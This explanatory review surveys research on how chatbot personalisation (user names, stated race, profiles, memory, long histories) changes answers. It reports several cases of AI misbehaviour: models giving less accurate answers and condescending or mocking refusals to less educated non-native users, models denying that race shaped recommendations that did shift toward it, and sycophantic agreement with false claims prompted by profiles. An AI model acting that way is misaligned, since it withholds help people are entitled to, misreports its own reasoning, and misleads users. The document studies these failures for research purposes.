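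Names are a harder case. Eloundou and colleagues say one could argue for ignoring a name's demographic associations, because nobody can reliably infer a person's demographics from a name, or for using them in some contexts, because this might benefit users on average. But an assistant that recommends Asian restaurants to everyone with an Asian-sounding name may please most of them and annoy the rest every time.

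### User names in ChatGPT

Eloundou and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, studied "first-person fairness", meaning fairness towards the person using the chatbot. Earlier research had mostly examined fairness towards third parties, such as job applicants whom a system ranks. At the time, ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15% of chats, and the name was the most common entry in its Memory feature.

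The researchers used 1.1 million English prompts from ChatGPT Plus subscribers and sorted most of them into 66 tasks, such as writing a story or debugging code. These tasks covered about 30% of real prompts. Six OpenAI models answered the prompts after being given user names typical of different genders and races. GPT-4o judged the answers, which limited how many private conversations people had to read.

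GPT-4o was a poor judge when the researchers told it which group had received each answer. It labeled almost any difference a harmful stereotype, and often did so again after they swapped the groups. They therefore withheld that information and had GPT-4o decide whether giving one answer to a woman and the other to a man would be a harmful stereotype, and if so, which answer would go to whom.

To remove differences due to chance, they subtracted the rate of reverse stereotypes:

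$$h(x) = \Pr[\text{stereotype}] - \Pr[\text{reverse stereotype}].$$

Suppose men and women each get education projects half the time in the ECE example. A quarter of random pairs will match the stereotype, with education for the woman and engineering for the man, and another quarter will reverse it, so the net rate is zero. If women get education projects 60% of the time and men 40%, then 36% of pairs will match the stereotype and 16% will reverse it. The net rate is 20%, the same as the difference between 60% and 40%.

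For models newer than GPT-3.5 Turbo, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% on random chats and below 1% on every task. Open-ended tasks had the highest rates, and GPT-3.5 Turbo exceeded 2% when writing stories. The quality of answers, including their accuracy and clarity, did not differ significantly by gender or race.

The average on random chats is low partly because many requests, such as simple arithmetic, leave little room for a stereotype. The figures for each task are therefore more useful to someone who mainly uses the chatbot for, say, stories or career advice.

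GPT-4o's verdicts on gender stereotypes correlated strongly (0.86) with the average human rating in a sample of 50 answer pairs. For race, the correlations were 0.75 for Asian–White comparisons, 0.67 for Black–White and only 0.34 for Hispanic–White. The finding that racial stereotypes were generally rarer than gender stereotypes is therefore less certain.

With GPT-4o mini, harmful stereotypes were about twice as common when the user's name was stored in Memory as when it was in Custom Instructions, a profile that users write themselves. The system message that introduces this profile describes it as irrelevant to 99% of requests and instructs the model to acknowledge it only when it is directly related. This wording may explain part of the difference, though the researchers didn't test it separately. If it does, developers could reduce stereotyping by changing the text around a prefix without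 removing anything from the prefix.

The researchers also compared four models before and after reinforcement learning, on random chats and 18 tasks chosen partly because they showed bias. Harmful gender stereotypes were roughly 3 to 12 times less common afterwards. For example, when asked "What is 44:4" before this training, GPT-4o mini told a user named Melissa about adults and infants, and a user named Anthony about chromosomes and genetic algorithms. Afterwards it told both that 44 divided by 4 equals 11. Preference tuning can therefore remove some unwanted differences between users, even though it pools the preferences of different people.

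### Recommendations that follow the user's race

Kantharuban and colleagues tested stronger signs of identity than a first name. They generated about 120,000 requests for recommendations of American universities or of neighbourhoods in New York, Los Angeles and Chicago. Some requests stated the user's race, others hinted at it by mentioning things associated with a racial group or by using features of a dialect, and others gave no sign of it. They then looked up what share of the students or residents in each recommended place were of the user's race.

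Stated race had the largest effect on recommendations. Associated interests or organisations had a smaller but consistently significant effect, while dialect had a minimal effect that was only occasionally significant. The exception was white users, whose recommendations resembled those for users who gave no sign of race.

After each set of recommendations, the researchers asked the model whether the user's race had influenced them. The table gives the average share of residents of the user's race in the neighbourhoods that Claude 3.5 Sonnet recommended:

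| User's race | No sign of race in the request | Race revealed, model denied its influence | Race revealed, model acknowledged its influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 42.6% | 42.4% | 50.0% |
| Black | 12.5% | 17.1% | 36.5% |
| Hispanic | 32.6% | 38.7% | 47.2% |
| Asian | 9.9% | 12.9% | 17.5% |

Kantharuban and colleagues report that, for the three non-White groups, every model they tested shifted its recommendations towards the user's race even when it denied that race had played a part. This pattern didn't hold equally across tasks. When GPT-4o mini denied that race had influenced its university recommendations for Black users, the universities it recommended had an average of 11.18% Black students, compared with 11.17% when the request gave no sign of race. Those denials seem to have been accurate on average.

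The last two columns also differ in how the user revealed their race. Models almost always acknowledged the influence of race when non-White users had stated it, but at most 7.7% of the time when users had only hinted at it. The gap between the columns therefore mostly reflects the difference between stating race and hinting at it. Models that denied the influence weren't necessarily concealing it deliberately, since a model can't observe what it would have recommended to someone else. Either way, asking the chatbot isn't a reliable way to find out whether race influenced its advice.

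Some users want neighbourhoods with a larger share of Black residents, so recommending them isn't necessarily bad. The models' explanations are clearer evidence of stereotyping. Even when students differed only in dialect and described similar grades and the same concern about cost, the models emphasised lenient admissions more for Hispanic students and part-time work more for Black students. Users who did want their race considered could also get a narrow set of options. The neighbourhoods that Llama 3.1 70B recommended to users who said they were Black contained only 7.8% of the three cities' Black residents, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's contained over half.

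### How a model guesses who the user is

A recommendation can follow a hint only if the model has connected the hint to a group. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, tried to observe this step inside three open models (Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B). They built 14,000 conversations from templates to control exactly what the user revealed. In each conversation, the simulated user introduces themselves and then asks for advice about food, drinks, hobbies or character traits in six more rounds.

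The introduction either states the user's age group, gender, race or socio-economic status, or gives no such information. The later topics are either neutral, such as bread or watching films, or stereotypically associated with a group, such as miso soup with Asian people and beer with men. In some conversations, the topics clash with the introduction, such as when a user who says he is a man asks about clothing design.

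The researchers measured the model's guess with linear probes, which are simple classifiers applied to the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. They trained the probes on introductions alone, adding a sentence such as "I think the gender of this user is". The probes classified each introduction as one of the groups or as "no information". The researchers also measured how improbable each group's name was as the model's next word. Finally, they had the user ask direct questions, such as "What is my race?", and indirect ones, such as a request for films about people from the user's background.

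When the topics were neutral, the models largely retained what the user had stated. After six rounds, the probe still identified the user's group over 90% of the time for Llama, but only 67% for age in OLMo.

When users had not stated their identity, stereotypical topics still changed the models' internal guesses about it. After conversations about stereotypically Asian topics, the probe classified Gemma's user as Asian 98.8% of the time, compared with 7.4% after neutral conversations. For Llama, the figure rose from zero to 24.6%. A developer who tested the models only with direct questions would usually have missed these guesses, because the models named the stereotyped group in at most 2% of answers. But when a user asked Llama for a story about a festival from "my culture" after a conversation about stereotypically Asian topics, it wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

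Some of these guesses are rational, since a hobby can be some evidence about gender. Neplenbroek and colleagues argue that a model still shouldn't personalise based on stereotypes alone. The conversations with clashing topics avoid this dispute, because once a user has said he is a man, his interest in clothing design is no reason to doubt it.

Stating an identity reduced the effect of stereotypes but often didn't remove it. For several groups, including users who said they were white or non-binary, the probe found the stereotyped identity in Gemma 56.4% to 74.2% of the time and the stated identity 23.9% to 39.3% of the time. In Llama, the effect came mainly from gender stereotypes, and the probe indicated the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time.

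The effect on written answers was smaller. In answers to indirect questions, only Gemma consistently mentioned the stereotyped group more often, and only for gender, by 7.8 to 26.3 percentage points. A probe can detect information in the model whether or not the model uses it. A probe trained only on introductions might also react to Asian food as a topic rather than to a belief that the user is Asian. The indirect answers are therefore better evidence of what a user would experience.

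### Correcting the guess

Neplenbroek and colleagues then used the probes to change the models' guesses. If $h$ is the list of numbers inside the model at a certain layer and $w_c$ is the probe's list of weights for group $c$, the correction is

$$h' = h + N\,w_c,$$

where $N$ sets its strength. Adding the weights for "male" makes the internal state look more like that of a model whose user has said he is a man. The researchers did this at several layers before the model wrote its answer.

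The method worked well when the user had stated an identity. For every model, the stated group was the least surprising one by the end of more than 77% of conversations with clashing topics, and for many groups this was true of every conversation. The models also mentioned the stated group more often in their answers. But if $N$ was too large, the answer broke down into just the group's name.

When the user had stated nothing about their identity, the researchers steered the models towards "no information". This made the stereotyped group less likely on the surprise measure for some attributes, but answers to indirect questions generally mentioned that group even more often. The method can replace a wrong guess with a known fact, but it can't stop a model from guessing. It also makes identity more prominent in the answer, which would be unhelpful if a man who likes clothing design only wants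 advice about fabrics. The experiments measured which group the models associated with the user, not whether the corrected answers were more useful.

### Accuracy and refusals

Factual questions give a matched test a clear standard, because the correct answer is the same for everyone. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, placed short biographies before 817 questions from TruthfulQA and 1,000 school science questions from SciQ. The biographies varied the user's education, English proficiency and country of origin. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B answered the questions with each biography and without any.

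On TruthfulQA, all three models were significantly less accurate for less educated users and for non-native speakers than without a biography. On the science questions, Claude showed the clearest drop, for less educated users, while GPT-4's drop was too small to distinguish from chance. Accuracy dropped most for users who were both less educated and non-native speakers.

Claude also refused to answer this last group almost 11% of the time, compared with 3.61% without a biography. The other two models didn't refuse them more often. The researchers read Claude's refusals and found condescending or mocking language in 43.74% of the refusals to less educated users, compared with less than 1% for highly educated users. In one refusal, Claude said the question seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". Claude answered the same questions correctly for other users,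 so it didn't lack the knowledge.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that preference tuning contributed. Annotators who know little about a subject may reward answers that confirm their misconceptions, so a model could learn to give less accurate answers to people who seem uninformed. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't compare models before and after tuning.

The biographies may also have exaggerated the effect. Language models wrote most of them, and the researchers acknowledge that the model-written ones contain caricatures. Some of the mocking replies were in broken English, as if Claude were imitating the user instead of answering. Few real users would introduce themselves this way before asking a science question, so the results show how these models could respond to a strong cue but don't measure how often they responded that way in ordinary use.

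The figures describe models from early 2024, but later studies have found related problems. *The Personalization Trap* (2025) tested the emotional understanding of 15 models with user profiles placed in their memory. The profiles significantly changed the scores of 11 models, although the right answers didn't depend on who the user was. The study also found age and gender biases in the models' emotional advice.

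Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, varied the user's English instead of describing it. They made 190,911 versions of real requests for help with writing, which differed in fluency, and had 34 open models respond. The answers mirrored the vocabulary and rhetorical quality of the request, though not its spelling mistakes, and their overall quality differed substantially between the least and most fluent versions. Some mirroring might suit a user who wants a letter in their own voice, but it is a clear disadvantage for someone who asked for help because they struggle to write well in English. The study shows that a model can give worse help without any description of the user, though it doesn't repeat Poole-Dayan and colleagues' experiment, since it covers writing instead of factual questions.

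### When the model plays the person

Other matched tests change the persona assigned to the model instead of the description of the user. Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023) used prompts such as "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself" and measured stereotypes in the responses.

Like other results about assigned personas, these don't carry over directly to users. A model told to play someone who left school at 12 might get a chemistry question wrong because the role seems to call for it, but still answer correctly when a user fits that description.

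### What a matched comparison leaves out

A matched test measures the effect of a particular cue, not the effect of belonging to a group. A name may also suggest age or social class, and a stated identity may suggest that the user wants it taken into account. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) compared explicit statements, names and conversation histories. The average answers for a given attribute were strongly correlated across cues, but the differences between groups depended on the cue. Very explicit cues produced stronger biases than subtler ones, which are often closer to what real users reveal. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) makes the same point. A model could therefore pass a test with names and fail one with stated identities.

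Holding the request fixed also excludes differences in what people ask and how they write. Let $q(x,p)$ be the quality of the answer to request $x$ with prefix $p$. Suppose group $A$ has the prefix $a$ and group $B$ has the prefix $b$. The gap in quality between the groups is

$$\mathbb{E}_{A}[q(x,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{B}[q(x,b)] = \mathbb{E}_{A}[q(x,a) - q(x,b)] + \big(\mathbb{E}_{A}[q(x,b)] - \mathbb{E}_{B}[q(x,b)]\big),$$

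where each average is over the requests that members of the group really make. A matched test estimates the first term on the right, the effect of changing the prefix. The second term is the effect of the groups' different requests. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that their name test can't detect it. Zhou and colleagues' experiment captures part of it by varying how the user writes. However, not all of the second term is unfair, since one group may simply ask harder questions.

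Real memories also contain much more than a name. According to *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), ChatGPT stores some facts because users ask it to and others because it infers that they may be useful. *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (2025) describes a test in which real users of ChatGPT and Gemini check that memory is on and then ask their own chatbots the same 13 questions. This is more realistic than using an invented profile, but the users' memories differ in many ways, so the comparison can't show which detail changed an answer. Asking each question again with memory off would isolate the effect of that user's memory as a whole.

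Even identical answers can serve some users worse than others. Kantharuban and colleagues found that when requests gave no sign of the user's race, the recommendations resembled those for White users. White users could therefore leave out their race and lose little, while other users had to reveal theirs to get recommendations that reflected it. A test that changed only users' names would show no bias in a model that gave everybody this default list. To find out which users the list suits, researchers would have to ask them.

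## How profiles and long histories can mislead a model about any user

A prefix can mislead a model whatever group the user belongs to. Suppose a user writes that rice left out overnight is safe to eat if you reheat it. This is false, because bacteria in the rice can produce a toxin that survives reheating, and anyone who believes it needs a correction. But a model might be less likely to correct the user if the prefix describes them as an experienced home cook. Matched tests can detect such effects too, if researchers vary the surrounding context instead of signs of the user's identity.

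### Profiles and inappropriate agreement

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy, the tendency of models to side with the user or flatter them. They counted agreement as sycophantic only when the model endorsed something it should have corrected, qualified or resisted, since agreeing with a correct claim is helpful.

Their test set, SycoDrift, contains 3,298 messages called probes. The researchers wrote each one to draw inappropriate agreement on behalf of a particular synthetic persona. The 953 personas come from an existing collection that includes a short profile and a long conversation history for each. The probes concern facts, moral questions, users' beliefs about themselves, their work, and the nature of AI. They vary in stakes and in how open the user seems to disagreement.

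Fourteen models answered the probes under 13 conditions. In some, the probe followed a one-paragraph profile of either the right persona or a different one. In others, it followed a conversation of about 32,000 tokens, with or without the right persona's profile. The researchers fixed all this text in advance, so each model wrote only the final answer. A language model then graded the answers using earlier annotations of whether each claim was valid. Its verdicts matched the majority of human judges on 92% of 299 examples, and the complete grading procedure matched experts on 93% of 99 others.

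Placing the matched profile directly before the probe raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points on average. Without any context the average rate was about 22%, so the profile increased it by roughly a third. The rate rose for all 14 models, from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. The average increase was almost the same for high-stakes claims (6.99 points) as for medium-stakes ones (6.94). Even without a profile, models agreed inappropriately 34.2% of the time with users who seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14.0% for the most open users.

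The researchers also found that, in three datasets of human preferences, preferred responses were more agreeable than the alternatives only slightly more often than they were less agreeable. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's dialogue data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. The preference for agreeable responses was often strongest where agreement was appropriate, which weakens the simple explanation that annotators taught models to flatter people.

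### What the controls rule out

When the profile described a different persona, inappropriate agreement rose by only 0.35 points, which could be chance. Simply adding a profile is therefore not enough to produce the effect. A long context is not enough either, because a conversation of maths, science and coding problems lowered the rate by 1.45 points.

The mismatched profile is an extreme control, however. For each probe, the researchers chose a persona as different as possible from the right one in age, gender, occupation, politics, and race or ethnicity. Models may have disregarded this profile because it clashed so obviously with the message. A real assistant's memory is more likely to describe the right person but include facts that are outdated or irrelevant to the request.

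The researchers also wrote each probe for its persona, which gave the matched profile an advantage. In the rice example, an experienced cook's profile suggests that the user knows about food, while a retired accountant's doesn't. A model might therefore agree because it has learned to echo what such a user seems to believe, or because it treats the profile as evidence that the claim is true. Both are mistakes when the claim is false, but they need different remedies, and the experiment doesn't distinguish them.

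### Why another person's conversation has an effect

The conversations had smaller effects than the profile. The table gives the change in inappropriate agreement, in percentage points, compared with the probe alone, and then the further change when the researchers added the matched profile:

| What came before the probe | Change without a profile | Further change from the matched profile |
|---|---|---|
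| Nothing | – | +7.0 |
| Technical problems | −1.5 | +3.9 |
| The persona's own conversation | +1.7 | +1.8 |
| Another persona's conversation | +2.2 | +2.8 |
| Half persona conversation, half technical | +2.6 | +1.8 |
| One tenth persona conversation, the rest technical | +2.4 | +2.0 |

Giving the model another persona's conversation raised inappropriate agreement slightly more than giving it the persona's own, so correct information about the user can't explain the effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues attribute it to the social character of the conversations. On this view, a long conversation about someone's life and feelings encourages a model to be accommodating, whereas maths encourages it to be analytical. A small amount of personal conversation seems to be enough, because the effect was about as large when such conversation made up a tenth of the text as when it made up half.

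The experiment didn't test this explanation directly. The conversations also contain the assistant's replies, so a model may simply continue in their style. Rewriting the replies in a neutral tone while leaving the user's messages unchanged would show which of the two is responsible.

The profile had less effect when a long conversation separated it from the probe. The researchers suggest that the distance weakens its influence and that the persona's own conversation makes it partly redundant. Redundancy can't be the whole explanation, because a conversation that conveyed the same information just as effectively should have raised agreement by about 7 points on its own, and this one raised it by 1.7. A one-paragraph description of a person next to the request evidently influences an answer more than 32,000 tokens of that person's history. Tang and colleagues found that written descriptions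 personalised answers better than raw examples did, so the form of prefix that tailors answers best may also be the most likely to prevent a needed correction.

### Histories from real users

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) used real histories from 38 American college students instead of synthetic ones. For two weeks, the students asked a chatbot based on GPT-4.1 Mini their everyday questions. Each student made 90 queries on average, which produced about 34,000 tokens of conversation, close to the length Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose.

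The researchers then had five models give personal advice, with and without each student's history. They adapted an earlier test based on a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. A model judge counted advice as agreeing with the user if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong. With a memory profile distilled from the student's conversations, agreement increased by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. For these three models, the profile was associated with a larger increase than the conversations themselves, as in the Meta study.

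Of the other two models, Llama 4 Scout became 25% more agreeable with the full conversations but didn't change significantly with a profile, and GPT-5.1 didn't change significantly with either. Even synthetic conversations unrelated to the student made Llama 4 Scout 15% more agreeable and Gemini 2.5 Pro 9% more, whereas in the Meta study technical text slightly lowered agreement. The Meta figure is an average over 14 models and uses only maths, science and coding, so text that is neutral for one model may not be neutral for another.

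If the advice scenarios came from Reddit, as in the earlier test, the students' profiles would usually have been unrelated to them. The profiles still raised agreement, while the mismatched profiles in SycoDrift did not. This may be because a profile of a student who likes running doesn't contradict a story about a quarrel with a flatmate, while a profile chosen to be as different as possible from the speaker often would. If so, the SycoDrift control makes unrelated facts look safer than they are.

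Jain and colleagues also asked the students to rate how far explanations of political topics reflected their own views. An explanation can take the user's side without endorsing any claim, by framing the topic as that side would. This mirroring increased only when the model could infer the student's politics. The students judged that GPT-4.1 Mini had understood their views at least somewhat accurately in 71% of cases, and Claude Sonnet 4 in 45%. Ratings were about 0.25 to 0.5 points higher on a four-point scale when the inference was accurate. A more accurate picture of the user can thus make an explanation more partisan, but the ratings didn't measure whether the students wanted that.

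### When to ignore a remembered preference

Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest leaving profiles out when a task calls for correction, much as Tang and colleagues proposed dropping the prefix for questions with an objective answer. But many requests need only some of what the system remembers. Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, use the example of someone who asks for audio to help them sleep. The assistant has stored the user's liking for music with a strong rhythm. A similarity search retrieves this preference because it and the request both concern audio, and the assistant recommends fast tracks.

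Their benchmark, RPEval, assigns one of three labels to each pair of a request and a preference. "Ignore" means the preference should not affect the answer, "support" means the answer should include both suggestions based on the preference and more general ones, and "dominate" means the answer should include only suggestions that fit the preference. For the question about coffee, a taste in films calls for "ignore", while a strict low-caffeine diet might call for "dominate". A liking for Thai food would call for "support" if the user asked where to take a group of friends.

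GPT-4.1 generated everyday requests and then invented preferences to fit each label. People checked over 1,000 of the 8,255 resulting examples and agreed on the label 91.86% of the time before discussing the disputed cases. The final test set has 953 examples. In the table, the first three columns show how often people and models chose the correct label for a single preference, and the last shows how often they labelled every preference correctly when there were several:

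| | Ignore | Support | Dominate | All of several preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 86% | 100% | 98% | 73% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6% | 84% | 24% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38% | 78% | 82% | 6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 28% | 34% | 96% | 6% |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 58% | 82% | 2% |

When a preference was irrelevant, the models wrongly used it 62% to 94% of the time, despite instructions to judge whether it applied. Picking one of the three labels at random would have been right a third of the time, and three of the four models did worse. Their written answers had the same bias. The models rarely overlooked a preference they should have used, but they often restricted an answer to what the user already liked or added suggestions the user didn't need.

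Feng and colleagues report that more capable models were worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences, and they attribute this to closer attention to the context. The table only partly supports this pattern. GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4.1, but Qwen2.5-7B, by far the smallest model, did worst.

Their remedy, RP-Reasoner, relies on how people choose their words. For a request $q$ and remembered preferences $m$, it estimates how probable each possible intention $i$ is:

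$$P(i \mid q, m) \propto P(q \mid i, m)\,P(i \mid m).$$

To estimate the first factor on the right, a language model predicts how the user would have phrased the request if they had intended $i$, then compares this with what they wrote. Someone who wanted rhythmic music would probably not have asked only for help with sleeping, so that intention fits the wording poorly. The second factor is how plausible the intention is given the information the system has about the user. Language models can't calculate either probability reliably, so the system ranks the intentions by each factor and chooses the one with the lowest sum of ranks.

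With several preferences in memory, RP-Reasoner handled all of them correctly in 24% of answers, compared with 6.7% for the best alternative prompting method tested. It also reduced the average severity of errors from 3.49 to 2.49 on a scale from 0 to 5. On failures collected from a commercial assistant, it handled every preference correctly in 73.4% of answers. Plain prompting already achieved 48.2% on these cases, so the improvement is smaller than the paper's claim to resolve about 80% of them might suggest. Reminding the model to check whether each preference applied lowered the figure to 12.6%.

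### Preferences that change over months

A preference can be relevant and correctly remembered but out of date. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who likes Socratic discussion until she becomes a chief executive. From then on she wants direct advice, but she never says so. An assistant that answers her next question with more questions has remembered the preference she stated but missed that it changed.

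Real conversations don't record when a preference changed, so the researchers started with the preferences and generated the conversations from them. Each of the 360 simulated users has linked preferences, such as diet, choice of restaurant and plans with friends. Life events occur over six months, and each has a 15% chance of changing two to five linked preferences. The user mentions the event in a conversation without stating the new preferences, although later conversations may reveal them. A full history averages about 4,300 turns and 163,000 tokens.

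To choose the 15%, the researchers surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks. At each survey, participants described a new experience they had planned and rated six preferences it might affect, then rated the same preferences again two weeks later. After 17.5% of the 470 events with complete ratings, between two and five of the six ratings had changed by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Some of these changes may have been unrelated to the event, because people don't always rate the same thing consistently. The main estimate excludes cancelled or postponed events, which could have shown how often ratings change when the planned experience doesn't happen. Most participants were also under 40 and worked in data annotation or AI training.

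The benchmark has 4,245 questions, 59% of them about a preference that has changed. In one, a restaurant owner preparing for a radio debate asks for a boost of confidence, and the model must choose among five replies. She used to find stories comforting, and one reply tells an inspiring story. The correct reply gives a three-step plan, because events in the previous two months have changed what she finds helpful. The benchmark includes only questions that five models all answered wrongly without the history, so a model's accuracy can fall below the 20% expected from random guessing.

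Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest accuracy of the 25 models tested on the whole benchmark, at 52.8%, compared with an average of 26.3%. On average, models answered 25.1% of questions correctly when the preference had changed and 27.9% when it hadn't. The small difference suggests that most of the difficulty is in working out a preference from such a long history, even when the preference stays the same.

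On questions about a changed preference, 29.2% of the models' wrong answers matched the earlier preference, compared with the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly over the four wrong replies. Given the models' average accuracy, they chose the reply matching the earlier preference on roughly 22% of these questions. Every model's share of such errors exceeded 25%, but the excess came almost entirely from questions generated by OpenAI's o3, where the share was 38.2%. It was 25.7% on questions generated by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 24.6% on those generated by Gemini 3 Flash, and these two sets make up 77% of the benchmark. These error patterns alone are weak evidence that models in general favor replies that match outdated preferences.

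A smaller experiment provides better evidence. For 200 questions, Li and colleagues removed everything from the history except the conversations that expressed the old preference, mentioned the event or expressed the new preference. In another version, they added one sentence in which the user states what changed. They tested two newer models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon:

| Context | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
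|---|---|---|
| Full history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Relevant conversations only | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| Relevant conversations and a sentence stating the change | 49.0% | 69.0% |
| The model's own notes on the relevant conversations | 21.5% | 42.0% |

Stating the change in preference helped, but removing the irrelevant text didn't, so the volume of that text wasn't the main obstacle. The models were evidently failing to infer a new preference from an event. The gains from stating the change were at least as large on the questions generated by Gemini 3 Flash as on the whole sample. Given only the relevant conversations, GPT-6 Astra chose the reply matching the earlier preference on 76 of the 200 questions, and Gemini 4 Argon did so on 47. These scores come from a sample and have a margin of error of six or seven points, so they aren't directly comparable with the 52.8% for Claude Opus 4.5.

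The researchers checked whether the events really implied the new preferences, since the models might have been right to infer nothing if they didn't. For 60 questions, three people saw the earlier preference and the user's account of the event, then chose from five possible preferences. The majority picked the intended one on 86.7% of the questions. People can usually make the inference from the relevant passage, but nobody tested whether they could do so after reading six months of conversation.

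The last row of the table matters for active prefixes because a model's notes about a user are an active prefix. Although the models were instructed to record any preference that had changed and why, they did worse with their notes than with the conversations. If a model misses a change while reading, it will leave the change out of its notes and may also omit the event that implied it.

Search didn't solve the problem either. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 52.1% on questions about changed preferences with the full history, but between 40.3% and 42.8% when a retrieval method selected ten turns from it. BM25, a common search method that ranks text by shared words, found the conversation about the event for only 18.5% of questions, while a random selection of the same size would have found it for 22.1%. A user's account of becoming a chief executive, for example, has few words in common with a question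 about how to phrase advice.

### Asking instead of guessing

If the assistant asked a user whether her new job had changed the kind of advice she wanted, she might reply with the sentence that helped GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. The gains of 22 and 11 points therefore show roughly how much one well-chosen question could help, if the assistant recognises when to ask it.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Proactive Personalization through Profile Customization for Individual Users in Dialogues*, trained a four-billion-parameter model to recognise when a user's profile lacks preferences it needs. Their system, PersonalAgent, reads a conversation one turn at a time and updates a written profile, so it doesn't need to reread the whole history. Before answering a request, it identifies the preferences the answer depends on and looks for them in the profile. If they aren't there,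 it asks the user.

To test this, the researchers built ALOE-Unseen, a set of 3,820 dialogues. In each one, the user's request depends on a fact from their full description that the conversation doesn't reveal, such as an allergy when they want a restaurant recommendation. PersonalAgent reached 68.4% accuracy, compared with 34.7% for the original model and 54.2% for the best alternative, ReAct, which prompts a model to alternate between reasoning and taking actions.

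PersonalAgent probably owes some of its advantage to training, since the researchers trained it on 90% of these dialogues, with explanations of what was missing. The test also has no cases in which the profile already contains the answer, so an agent that asked a question before every reply could do well on it and still be tiresome to use.

The accuracy figures don't include what questions cost the user in time and patience. The earlier example of brief and detailed answers shows how this cost could be weighed. If the assistant knows only the user's group, its best guess is wrong for 30% of people. Asking everyone is then worthwhile if answering a question costs less than 0.30 times as much as receiving the wrong kind of answer. Once the assistant has seen two of each user's past choices, its guesses are wrong for only 13.6% of people, and a question has to be less than half as costly to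 be worth asking. (This assumes that the question settles the matter, and that the assistant would otherwise act on its best guess.)

If the user can fix the problem by replying "shorter, please", a wrong guess is little more trouble than a question would have been, and the assistant should usually just answer. A person with high blood pressure who receives the standard answer about coffee may never realise that anything was missing, so a question is worth asking in that case even if it rarely changes the answer. In the Pell Grant example, knowing each student's income would raise average utility from 2.0 to 2.8, so asking about it would be worthwhile on average as long as the question itself lowered each student's utility by less than 0.8. Some students might find the question intrusive enough to lower their utility by more than that.

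### Invented histories and real ones

Invented personas and histories, like other simulated users, can reveal a failure and the text that triggers it, but not how often it happens in ordinary use. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe their personalisation experiment as a stress test because they wrote the probes to provoke agreement and supplied complete profiles, whereas a real assistant's memory may be sparse and full of errors. Similarly, RPEval's designers chose how many irrelevant preferences to include. If a real system rarely retrieves irrelevant preferences, a model that misuses most of them may still do little harm.

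The model that writes the histories can also affect the result. The same 25 models seemed strongly drawn to outdated preferences when o3 wrote the histories, but hardly at all when either of two other models did. A study that used only one of these generators would have confidently found either a strong effect or almost none, depending on which one it used.

With real histories, it is hard to know what the user prefers. Jain and colleagues had two weeks of conversation from each student but no record of whether the student's preferences changed in that time. Li and colleagues' survey has repeated ratings of preferences but no conversations with an assistant. A study could collect both conversations and repeated ratings from the same people, and ask them at intervals which of two answers they would now prefer. This would show how often an assistant's picture of a user goes out of date and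 whether the user minds.
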